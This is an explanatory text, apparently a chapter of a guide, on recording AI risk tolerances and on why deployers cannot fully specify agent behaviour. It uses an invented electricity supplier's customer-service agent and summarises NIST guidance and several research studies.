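Suppose that the interviewer asks four people at the supplier how many missed medical conversations are tolerable. Their answers, which are invented, differ enormously.

| Respondent | Answer | Misses a year | What the respondent had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the board | "None" | 0 | What the company should aim for |
| Operations director | One in ten years | 0.1 | When to switch off the agent |
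| Head of customer service | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | What the developer has promised |
| Night-shift supervisor | "No more than we miss now" | 6 | Present performance |

Much of this disagreement would disappear if everybody answered the same question, such as "how many misses in a year would make you switch off the agent?" Some would probably remain, as it did among Spetzler's executives, who had worked together for years. One of his imaginary projects would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million, so it would break even on average at about a 45% chance of success, but the most cautious executive required a 95% chance.

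Spetzler criticised an earlier study for simply averaging the answers. Instead, he sent each executive a report that showed everybody's answers without names, with the reader's own marked in red. About six months after the first interviews, he questioned the seven most senior executives again. Their answers were fairly consistent with their earlier ones, and one still insisted on considering only the average outcome. After two negotiation sessions, they agreed on a single risk policy for a trial.

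The middle managers whom Spetzler retested gave answers closer to the average in the report. He took this as a sign that they would welcome a policy from above, but they may also have learned which answers were safe to give. The supplier should therefore write down the night-shift supervisor's answer before circulating anybody else's. The supervisor has no authority to accept the six misses a year, but the board needs to know about them.

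With that fact, the directors can discuss more than their attitudes. The chair's "none" is impossible to test, and the present call centre doesn't achieve it either. The supplier can meet the operations director's limit if it pays for the fixed rule and the supervisor's checks. If the chair still insists on "none", the supplier has to stop the agent handling power cuts at all, and somebody should tell the board that its own staff would then miss about six of these calls a year.

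## How risk tolerances are recorded

Suppose the electricity supplier's board adopts the operations director's limit of one missed medical conversation in ten years. If nobody writes the limit down, the next director may never hear of it, and staff won't know when they have broken it. Organisations use several documents to record decisions like this.

| Document | Who usually writes it | Main contents | Decision it settles |
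|---|---|---|---|
| Appetite statement | The board or other senior leaders | A kind of risk and roughly how much of it is acceptable | Which risks are worth taking for which aims |
| Tolerance statement | The managers of a department or programme | A limit for one use, with any conditions | Whether that use may start or continue |
| Threshold | Risk staff, with the approval of whoever owns the tolerance | A likelihood and a severity | When an estimate of risk requires somebody to act |
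| Risk register | Risk staff and the owners of each system | One line per risk, with its rating, owner and treatment | Which risks get money and attention first |
| Hazard log | The people responsible for one system's safety | Each hazard's causes, controls and remaining risk | Whether the system is safe enough to use |

### Appetite and tolerance statements

*Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes how direction on risk passes down an organisation. Senior leaders may delegate the appetite statement on a specialised subject to someone such as the head of information security. Managers then turn each appetite into tolerances, and the people who run individual systems turn those tolerances into requirements. Leaders receive the results through risk registers and may revise the statements.

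The made-up retailer and university described earlier come from this NIST guidance. The first three rows below paraphrase the guidance's other examples, and the last row is for the made-up supplier.

| Organisation | Appetite | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Mission-critical systems must have protection from known vulnerabilities. | Staff must patch the most severe vulnerabilities in these systems within 14 days of discovery. |
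| Healthcare provider | The board has a low appetite for exposures caused by weak access control. | Some devices can't yet support advanced authentication, but every critical application must use more than one factor. |
| Internet provider | The company has a low appetite for missing its agreed service levels. | Staff must apply patches by the deadline, after testing, without reducing availability below the agreed level. |
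| Electricity supplier | The supplier accepts very little risk to customers' health for the sake of quicker service. | The supplier may miss no more than one medical conversation in ten years. |

The agency's tolerance is easy to check, but it limits only how long a safeguard may take, so the remaining risk could still be large. The healthcare provider's tolerance has the same limitation. If the supplier wrote only that staff must open every handover within two minutes, it could meet its tolerance every month while the agent overlooked insulin fridges. The internet provider's tolerance contains no figures, so nobody can apply it without finding the patching deadlines and the service agreements.

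An organisation that already has risk appetite and tolerance statements for cybersecurity could add AI risks to them. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a December 2025 draft that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. For each outcome in the framework, the draft discusses considerations specific to AI and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. One of these outcomes is that an organisation establishes and maintains appetite and tolerance statements. For the supplier, adding AI to its cybersecurity statements would cover a thief who redirects refunds, but probably not a family who writes "breathing machine", because that is not a security failure.

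*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) explains how to use registers of technology risks as input to a risk profile for the whole organisation. It is the draft of SP 800-221 Revision 1 that NIST announced in October. NIST lists AI among the disciplines the draft covers, alongside privacy, supply chains and others. The aim is to express all these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with non-technical ones. The revision also updates the treatment of risk capacity, which usually means how much loss an organisation could survive, regardless of how much its leaders are willing to accept.

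Common terms would help the supplier's board choose between, say, a safer agent and a new billing system. But the three categories don't fully cover an injury to a customer. Compensation is financial and bad publicity is reputational, while the injury itself counts only if the supplier treats customers' safety as part of its mission. The appetite statement should therefore mention health.

The Playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has two items on risk tolerance. MAP 1.5 calls on organisations to determine and document their tolerances. GOVERN 1.3 covers using them to decide how much risk management each system needs. For this, NIST suggests policies that rate every AI system on the same scale, such as red, amber and green, and allow ratings to change over a system's life.

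GOVERN 1.3 describes risk tolerances as ranging from "negligible to critical", which is confusing because these are levels of risk, not limits on it. A deployer that copied the wording might record that its agent is "critical" without deciding whether it may use the agent. NIST plans to update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

### Thresholds: a pair, a curve or a matrix

A tolerance is easier to apply when it includes a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on how much estimated risk is acceptable, in terms of likelihood and severity. The paper is written for companies that develop the most capable models, but its possible forms of threshold come from older industries.

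The simplest record of a risk tolerance pairs an outcome with a maximum probability or frequency. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The supplier's record pairs one missed medical conversation with a frequency of 0.1 a year.

An average does not distinguish rare large accidents from frequent small ones. If a failure of the queue software during a storm would leave 30 families without help once in 300 years, the average is 0.1 families a year. The average would be the same if one family were left without help every ten years, but most directors would probably consider the storm failure worse. A curve can reflect this by allowing larger events less often. The supplier might allow an incident that affects at least one family once in ten years, and an incident that affects at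 least ten families only once in 1,000 years. The storm failure would exceed the second limit. For deaths, regulators often use several such pairs of values, which engineers plot on an F/N diagram with the number of deaths on one axis and their frequency on the other.

Nobody can observe whether something happens once in 1,000 years, so the supplier would have to estimate the rate from how often storms occur and how often the queue software fails. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, especially if storms cause the software to fail.

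The third form is a matrix, which divides likelihood and severity into bands and gives each combination a rating. It suits organisations that can describe a risk as "unlikely" or "severe" but have no figures for it.

#### What a threshold triggers

Koessler and colleagues explain that organisations can set several thresholds, each with its own consequence. For example, the supplier's risk officer might inform the operations director when the estimate exceeds 0.05 misses a year. Above 0.1, the director might add staff, and above 0.5, the agent might stop handling power cuts. Thresholds can also differ between groups. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools and hospitals. The supplier could set a stricter threshold for ventilators than for insulin fridges, because a fridge stays cold for a while without power.

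Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for managers to decide afterwards that whatever risk they have is acceptable. Using one unit for different risks can also help an organisation spend its safety budget consistently. But a fixed limit gives managers a reason to produce low estimates. If the head of customer service wants the agent to stay online and also estimates its misses, the estimate will tend to fall just below the limit, so someone else should make it.

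Koessler and colleagues worry mainly that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Capabilities are easier to measure, so they recommend that developers use risk thresholds mostly to help set capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs more safeguards. Risk estimates can also inform a decision directly but should not determine it alone.

A deployer can use the same indirect approach. The supplier does this when it tests the agent against a rate of 1 in 1,000 and relies on other safeguards to catch most of the misses. The estimates for wrong refunds are good enough to use directly because the supplier can count the refunds every month.

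### When a matrix ranks risks in the wrong order

Suppose the supplier's finance team uses this invented matrix.

| Chance in a year | Loss below £10,000 | Loss of £10,000 to £100,000 | Loss above £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 25% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 5% to 25% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Below 5% | Green | Green | Amber |

The team rates two risks. The agent might quote old prices after a price change, which has a 30% chance of costing £12,000 in compensation. A software error might pay 475 customers £200 each in one night, which has a 20% chance of costing £95,000.

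| Risk | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | Red | 0.30 × £12,000 = £3,600 |
| Overnight refunds | Amber | 0.20 × £95,000 = £19,000 |

The team would deal with the old prices first, although the overnight refunds have more than five times the expected loss. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, as here, and that they can be worse than useless when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. The supplier's risks follow that pattern, from frequent but mild errors such as wrong refunds to rare but severe ones such as missed ventilators.

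Different bands would not remove the problem. Wherever two cells in the same column have different colours, a risk just above the likelihood boundary between them outranks a risk just below it, even if the first has the smallest loss in the band and the second has the largest. The lower-ranked risk can then have the larger expected loss, by a factor of almost the width of the band, which is ten in the middle column. Narrower bands reduce this error but require more precise estimates, and a team that can make those may not need a matrix.

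Ratings also hide differences between risks in the same cell. A 6% chance of losing £11,000 and a 24% chance of losing £99,000 are both amber, but the second has 36 times the expected loss. A manager can also turn a red risk amber without reducing it. A 30% chance of losing £50,000 is red, but if the manager lists two causes separately, each with a chance of about 15%, the register shows two amber risks.

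A reasonable defence of matrices is that the alternative is often no record at all. To fill one in, people have to name a risk, rate its likelihood and severity, and accept the action assigned to the resulting colour. Colleagues can then challenge the rating, even if they would never calculate an expected loss. For example, a call-centre supervisor can see that "unlikely" is wrong for something that happened twice last winter.

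This defence supports using a matrix to force a decision about each risk, but not using the colours to rank risks or divide a budget. The supplier should write any figures it has next to the colours and use those figures to compare risks. It should also rate harm to health separately from financial loss, so that choosing a column doesn't require anyone to decide how many pounds a missed ventilator is worth.

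### From a tolerance to measurable indicators

One missed conversation in ten years is too rare for staff to monitor directly, so the supplier needs something it can measure more often. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 a year, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one miss in any year. Neither a miss in the first year nor a year without one would prove whether the supplier was within its limit.

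*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes two kinds of measure. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how large the risk is, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. An organisation sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level to keep the risk within the tolerance.

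In one fictional example, a developer has to reach a specified level of security once its model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. This is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't reach that level, it has to pause development until it can. The tolerance (the 1% limit), the risk indicator (the Cybench score) and the control indicator (the security level) depend on one another, so setting any two determines the third.

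For the supplier, this relationship is simple enough to write down. Let *T* be the tolerance in misses a year, *m* the number of medical conversations a year that the agent fails to hand over, and *c* the share of those that other safeguards catch. The supplier stays within its tolerance if:

*m* × (1 − *c*) ≤ *T*

The safeguards therefore have to catch at least this share:

*c* ≥ 1 − *T*/*m*

With *T* at 0.1, the required catch rate rises as the agent gets worse or receives more medical conversations.

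| Situation | Agent's misses a year (*m*) | Required catch rate (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| An improved agent misses 1 in 2,000 | 0.6 | 83.3% |
| The agent misses 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 91.7% |
| The agent misses 1 in 1,000, but medical conversations double | 2.4 | 95.8% |
| A new version misses 1 in 200 | 6 | 98.3% |

The third row is easy to overlook because the agent has not changed. An acceptance test would give the same result as before, but the supplier would have twice as many families waiting. The risk indicators should therefore include the number of medical conversations as well as the agent's miss rate.

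The supplier could measure the catch rate by planting test conversations that the agent deliberately leaves alone and checking whether the other safeguards find them. Three a month would give 36 a year, just over the 35 or so needed to show a catch rate of 91.7% if the safeguards miss none. Showing a rate of 98.3% would take about 180 tests.

The calculation is easier for the supplier than for the companies Campos and colleagues have in mind. The supplier can count its medical conversations, but nobody has a good estimate of how much a given test score raises the chance of a $500 million cyberattack. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts, but acknowledge that such links are still hard to quantify. Both calculations also depend on anticipating the right failures. The supplier's formula does not cover a conversation that the agent hands over correctly but staff never open, so the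 supplier needs a separate indicator for that.

### Developers seldom state a tolerance in numbers

Even companies that specialise in AI have rarely written a complete risk tolerance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which describe how the companies intend to manage catastrophic risks. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on Campos and colleagues' proposals.

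| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall scores | 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |
| Highest scores for defining a risk tolerance | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% |
| Companies that scored at least 25% for describing a tolerance in words | 8 of 12 |
| Companies that expressed a tolerance as probability multiplied by severity | 0 of 12 |

Some companies defined only part of a risk threshold. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but set no tolerance for losing control of its AI. The companies scored almost nothing for explaining how they chose a tolerance.

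Three of the researchers, including Campos, had helped write the proposals behind the criteria, so they were grading companies against their own standard. The percentage scores involve judgement and cover published commitments, not what companies do internally. Anthropic also replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment. However, the finding that no company gave both a probability and a severity depends much less on judgement than the scores do.

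These companies are developers, not deployers. They have to consider what millions of strangers might do with a general-purpose model, including causing disasters that have never happened before. The electricity supplier has one use for the model, known customers and recordings of past calls, so it should find a numerical tolerance easier to write. But it has fewer specialists, and its developer's framework may not contain a number it can copy.

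Stelling and colleagues also point to commitments that companies weakened when they revised their frameworks. Without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely lowered its standards. The supplier's own staff would have the same difficulty if someone raised a limit from 0.1 to 0.5 misses a year without recording why.

### The risk register

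A risk register lists different risks together so that managers can compare them. In the template that Quinn and colleagues describe, each line describes what might happen and gives its category, likelihood, impact and resulting exposure. A separate "risk detail record" holds the history, the analysis and the names of those responsible, which would not fit on one line. Campos and colleagues suggest adding the risk before and after safeguards, the paired indicators, and a plan with deadlines and resources.

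Three lines from the supplier's register might look like this, with invented figures.

| Risk | Current exposure | Tolerance | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays refunds that customers are not owed. | £10,000 a month | £5,000 a month | Reduce: staff approve refunds above £50. | Head of customer service |
| A software error pays hundreds of refunds in one night. | 20% chance a year of losing £95,000 | 5% chance a year of losing more than £50,000 | Reduce and transfer: cap total refunds per hour and buy insurance. | Finance director |
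| Nobody helps a family that depends on medical equipment. | 0.1 misses a year | 0.1 misses a year | Accept, while both existing safeguards stay in place. | Operations director |

If the exposure is within the tolerance, the owner may accept the risk. Otherwise, they can reduce it or transfer part of it, for example through insurance. If no affordable treatment works and managers won't raise the tolerance, the organisation has to avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the service. Quinn and colleagues expect this to be rare, but treat it as a reason to involve risk staff early.

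The third risk cannot usefully be transferred, because insurance can pay the supplier's costs after a missed ventilator but does nothing for the family. The register entry for this risk also shows that the supplier is exactly at its limit, with no margin for a busier winter or a worse version of the agent. An entry that recorded only "within tolerance" would not show this.

Registers are also useful for adding risks together. Suppose the supplier later buys a telephone agent and a system that texts customers during power cuts, each with a limit of one missed family in ten years. All three systems could meet their limits while the supplier as a whole missed three families in ten years. Quinn and colleagues note that managers may need to tighten individual tolerances when the combined exposure is too large. They can do so only if the three project teams count misses in the same way.

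A risk register describes risks at one point in time and has little room for their causes. The night-shift supervisor would not learn from it which words the agent fails to recognise.

### The hazard log

Deployers can borrow detailed requirements from two standards used by the English health service. DCB0160 covers organisations that put health IT systems into use, and DCB0129 covers the manufacturers. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers have to manage clinical risks, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to the NHS, an organisation that adopts a system must consider how it will use it, check that the developer complies with DCB0129, and carry out its own clinical risk assessment. It should not adopt technology that fails to meet the standards.

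The deploying organisation starts with the manufacturer's hazard log and adds hazards from its own wards, staff and procedures. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers' hazard logs to track each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or timestamps. The supplier's documents must be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed assessment.

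DCB0160 dates from June 2018, and NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists it as active. A consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026, but NHS England had apparently not announced an outcome by early December. The current version therefore still applies, but its successor may require a different log.

The supplier is outside the health service and has no duty to follow DCB0160, but it could keep a similar log. This is an invented entry.

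| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent is handling a conversation from a home where someone depends on medical equipment, and no member of staff knows. |
| Possible harm | The equipment stops and the person dies or suffers a serious injury. |
| Causes | The customer uses unfamiliar words, or asks only when the power will return. |
| Existing controls | The agent hands over conversations that mention medical equipment. |
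| Initial risk | 1.2 misses a year |
| Further controls | A fixed rule checks the account for medical equipment, and a supervisor checks power-cut conversations every 15 minutes. |
| Residual risk | 0.1 misses a year |
| Evidence | Acceptance test, planted conversations and review of complaints |
| Status | Open: the developer is adding everyday names for equipment. |

Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that people interpret two of these fields, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", in many different ways, and that the subject always comes up in its training. In the supplier's entry, the initial risk is 1.2 misses a year if the agent's own handover counts as an existing control. If "initial" means before any controls, the agent hands over nothing and the figure is 1,200. Both could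 be correct, but anyone who compared the two would think the safeguards had improved a thousandfold. The log should therefore name the controls that each estimate assumes.

In logs of this kind, a matrix often determines whether a hazard is acceptable. The example matrix in the guidance to DCB0160 has five levels of severity and five of likelihood. Depending on the combination, the organisation may accept the risk, may accept it only if further reduction is impractical, or must reduce it first. This gives the person who signs the log a clear rule, but wide bands can hide the effect of a useful safeguard. If the lowest likelihood on the supplier's matrix were "less than once a year", 0.6 and 0.1 misses a year would have the same rating. The supervisor's 15-minute checks account for that difference, but the ratings would not show it, and somebody looking for savings might cancel the checks.

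### A complete entry for the electricity supplier

The supplier's tolerance for missed medical conversations might finally read as follows. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Web chats in English that the agent handles, including during power cuts |
| Appetite | The supplier accepts very little risk to customers' health for the sake of quicker service. |
| Limit | No more than 0.1 missed medical conversations a year, or one in ten years, after all safeguards |
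| What counts as a miss | Someone in the home depends on equipment on the supplier's list, the conversation mentions the equipment or a power cut, and no member of staff opens it within 20 minutes. |
| Measure | The agent's miss rate in the acceptance test, the monthly number of medical conversations, the result of three planted conversations a month, and any real misses found in complaints or chat logs |
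| Warning level | The agent misses more than 1 in 1,000, medical conversations exceed 100 a month, or the safeguards fail to catch a planted conversation. |
| Owner | The operations director, who answers to the board |
| Who takes the measurements | The risk officer, who has no stake in the agent's savings |
| Action at the warning level | The owner adds staff or safeguards within a week, or stops the agent from handling power cuts. |
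| Action on breach | After any real miss, the supervisor on duty immediately stops the agent from handling power cuts and tells the owner. The agent resumes only when the owner has signed a record of the cause and the remedy. |
| Changes to the limit | Only the board may change it, and the minutes must include the reason. |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, and earlier after a real miss, a major storm or a new version of the model |

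One real miss triggers the action on breach, even though it doesn't prove statistically that the yearly rate is above 0.1. The supplier would therefore sometimes switch off an agent that was within its limit, which would slow replies for a few days, but if it waited for proof, several more families would go without help.

The warning level needs more thought, because the supplier already receives about 100 medical conversations a month. Normal variation would take the monthly total above 100 almost half the time, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warning. If monthly totals vary as random arrivals usually do, a level of 120 would give a false warning only about once in four years. But a lasting rise to 115 could then go unnoticed, so the risk officer should also check the average over several months.

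## Why deployers cannot fully specify what an AI system should do

The electricity supplier now has a limit on missed medical conversations, a test for its agent and a director who is accountable for the result. The agent will still receive messages like these three invented examples.

| Customer's message | One reply that fits the requirements | Another reply that fits them |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 34 degrees in here, the fan is off and Mum is 89. When will it be back?" | The agent gives the expected time and ends the conversation. | The agent hands over, because heat can kill an 89-year-old. |
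| "Forget the refund. I can't do this any more." | The agent cancels the claim and thanks the customer. | The agent hands over, because the customer may be in despair. |
| "The lady at number 12 has a ventilator and isn't answering her door. Is her power off too?" | The agent hands over without answering, to protect another customer's privacy. | The agent hands over and confirms the power cut, so that the neighbour gets help. |

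The supplier requires a handover when a customer mentions equipment on its list, or asks about a power cut from an account that lists such equipment. A fan isn't on the list. The agent may also hand over up to 5% of other conversations, so either reply to the first two messages is allowed. It must hand over the third, but nobody has decided what it may tell the neighbour before doing so.

This is called underspecification. The written requirements omit things that matter, so several conflicting behaviours all satisfy them. The supplier could write a rule for each of these messages, but next week's messages would expose other gaps.

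Safety engineers described a similar problem before language-model agents existed. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified the "semantic gap". They attribute it to the complexity of both the system and its surroundings, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Deployers' requirements can also conflict, and deployers may not know what they want until they see what the system does.

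### Judgements that people cannot put into a rule

An experienced call-centre worker would probably pause if a customer wrote "I can't do this any more", perhaps because the customer had been writing calmly until then. But the worker would struggle to state a rule that covered this customer and excluded everyone who is merely fed up with the form.

When a machine takes over such a task, its specification has to include the interpretation and ethical judgement that a person used to supply without instructions. *Safe AI* (2022) describes human intuition and ethical judgement as "non-specifiable". That is slightly too strong, because people can often state part of the rule. The supplier could easily require a handover whenever a customer mentions suicide, but the cases that such rules don't cover are difficult to specify.

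Car makers encountered this problem with perception systems, which use machine learning to recognise what is around a vehicle. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. One practitioner described labelling images to show whether another vehicle is in the driver's own lane. Drivers judge this constantly, but the people labelling the images didn't know how to label a car halfway through a lane change. Another participant thought it "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". That participant's team expected to start with rough requirements and discover the rest through road tests.

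Employees cope with incomplete rules partly because they can get help. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds gaps and contradictions in the written policies that AI customer-service agents follow in tests. In an airline example, agents disagree about whether upgrading the cabin first makes an otherwise fixed booking changeable. A human employee would know how the airline usually treats such requests or could ask a supervisor, but an AI agent often has neither that knowledge nor anyone to ask.

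### Situations that nobody can list

Burton and colleagues use city driving as an example of an environment that no one can fully describe in advance. Streets contain people and vehicles of many sizes and speeds, and people will change how they behave once driverless cars are common.

Practitioners struggled even to decide how to measure whether they had covered enough situations. One participant in Habibullah and colleagues' study asked what it would mean to cover child pedestrians, since a dataset could contain plenty of children but too little variety among them. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), six of the ten practitioners interviewed said that requirements for variety or completeness were missing. One team had agreed to collect data in "varying weather conditions", but nobody knew what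 that meant. Another interviewee asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. The systems they describe learned from labelled images, so a team that forgot to include snow could expect poor results in snow. A general-purpose language model has already learned about heatwaves from its training text, so the supplier's agent can understand the first message without being given examples. But someone still has to decide what the agent should do in response, and nobody can decide this for a situation they haven't thought of.

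Reading the agent's conversations is a slow way to find such situations. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many conversations are needed. As with the acceptance test, the number for 95% confidence is about three divided by a rate, here the share of conversations with a violation that the reader would notice. If an unwritten requirement applies to 20% of conversations and the agent violates it half the time, a reader who notices every violation needs to read 29 conversations. The supplier's hazards are much rarer. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a frail person in dangerous heat and the agent mishandles half of these, the reader needs about 6,000. If the reader notices only half of the mistakes, because the replies are polite and the facts correct, the number doubles to about 12,000.

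### Requirements that conflict

The neighbour's message creates a conflict between a customer's privacy and her safety. The supplier has to decide which matters more, and by how much, so more detailed wording wouldn't resolve the conflict.

Requirements that seem compatible can also conflict. Yang and colleagues took lists of 20 requirements for a task and checked whether stating one made a model worse at meeting another. In 11.4% of pairs, accuracy on the other requirement fell by more than 5%. For example, models were worse at explaining computer code to beginners when they also had to describe how the code handles errors or which libraries it needs, with accuracy falling by up to 41.1%.

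If the deployer doesn't specify which outcome it wants, the conversation may determine it. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests agents on product returns where the shop's policy allows more than one outcome. The customer's personality predicted how favourable the outcome was, and the disposition given to the agent predicted how often it refused. If the supplier's agent behaved similarly, two households with the same £40 claim could get different answers because they worded their messages differently.

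### Criteria that change as people see outputs

In other cases, the deployer has not yet formed a view. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who had built products on language models. Their task was to write automatic checks for a model that picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Participants chose criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool then selected the checks that agreed best with their marks.

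The participants' criteria changed as they marked outputs, a change the researchers call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had required every name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it", was unsure whether a ban on hashtags meant that the model should leave out Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike".

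Relaxing "every" to "most" could mean that the original criterion was needlessly strict, or that the participants had got used to the model's mistakes. The study doesn't show which. Getting used to mistakes would be dangerous for the supplier. A reviewer who reads 50 chats in which the agent hands over in its second reply might decide that that is soon enough.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs, which change with every new model. However, participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and didn't deploy anything, so the study doesn't show whether more time would have been enough.

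A later test found drift in the criteria of people who know a subject well but don't build AI. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three models' answers to each request and revised their criteria. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand until they had seen some answers, and then wrote 4.2 each on average. One dietitian ruled out two diets only after a model had recommended them.

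That last change was clearly an improvement, but others may not have been. Participants also began to require features that happened to be in the answers they saw. After reading an answer that opened with a verdict on a breakfast cereal, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should give the verdict right away. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether participants were refining their standards or fitting them too closely to a few examples. All participants in a subject saw the same answers, so the study can't show whether different examples would have led to different criteria.

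Criteria drift complicates acceptance tests, because their statistics are valid only if both sides set the pass mark beforehand. The supplier's staff therefore need to read many replies before they write the test, and must not change it after seeing the results.

### Behaviour that comes from training

A deployer's instructions determine only part of what an agent does, and most of the rest comes from its training. Burton and colleagues explain that training once looked like a way around the semantic gap because a system could learn from examples what nobody could specify. But someone then has to show that the system learned what people intended. In their example, a model assigns a probability of 83% to an object being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human, it assigns 26% to a pedestrian and a higher probability to a road sign.

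Yang and colleagues measured what language models do when their written instructions, called a prompt, leave out requirements. The tasks were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they compiled 20 requirements from published prompts, a language model's suggestions and errors in models' outputs. They kept a requirement from the latter two sources only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important. One requirement for travel advice was to mention visa rules.

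Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in combinations that omitted each requirement equally often. A script or another language model then checked whether each output met all 20. A person reviewed 1,095 of these checks and agreed with 95.6% of them.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unstated requirements that a model met anyway, in at least 98% of outputs | 41.1% |
| The same, for requirements about format | 70.7% |
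| The same, for requirements that apply only in some situations | 22.9% |
| Average fall in accuracy when a requirement went unstated | 22.6% |
| Largest fall in accuracy when a requirement went unstated | 93.1% |
| Unstated requirements on which accuracy fell by more than 20% after a model update | 5.9%, almost twice the rate for stated ones |

The 41.1% is approximate, because the automated checks could not reliably distinguish 98% from, say, 96%. But the difference between format requirements and situational ones is large enough to take seriously. Models are good at meeting unstated requirements that apply to every answer, such as opening with a summary. This is a problem for the supplier because nearly all of its safety requirements apply only in some conversations, such as those with someone who depends on a ventilator.

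Prompt writers seem to focus on the wrong requirements. Models met 65.2% of the requirements in published prompts without being told to, and only 14.3% of those requirements were about particular situations.

An update can also change behaviour that the deployer never specified. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to write easy-to-skim product descriptions when the prompt didn't ask for them. Suppose the supplier's agent warns customers not to light a barbecue indoors during a power cut, although nobody told it to. A new version might stop giving the warning but still pass all 3,000 tests for medical handovers, so the supplier would have no reason to look for the change.

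### Stating everything

Writing every requirement into the prompt also caused errors. Models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o followed each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 did so 79.7% of the time. If errors were independent, an agent that followed each of 19 requirements 85% of the time would meet all of them in only about 5% of its replies.

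Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the 19-requirement prompts for Llama 3.3. One program searched for the best subset of requirements to state, which raised accuracy on the full list by 3.8 percentage points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Another program rewrote the prompts, mostly by reordering and merging requirements, and raised accuracy by 5.8 points. The average gain was 4.8 points, but product descriptions improved by about eight points with either program and travel advice by less than one.

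A deployer can sensibly leave what a model already does out of its specification while that model is in use. But the deployer then depends on unstated behaviour, which is more likely than stated behaviour to disappear in an update.

### Newer models

The main models in these experiments, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3, are now old. Yang and colleagues later found similar patterns for health advice and lesson planning, and with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the 2026 studies described here repeats the experiment on current models, so they can't show whether the 41.1% has risen, but they do provide evidence about what agents do when instructions are incomplete.

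The largest is *AM-Bench*, in which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its work. Each of the 48 office and computing tasks, such as setting permissions for a folder, had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Each model attempted every version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

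| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
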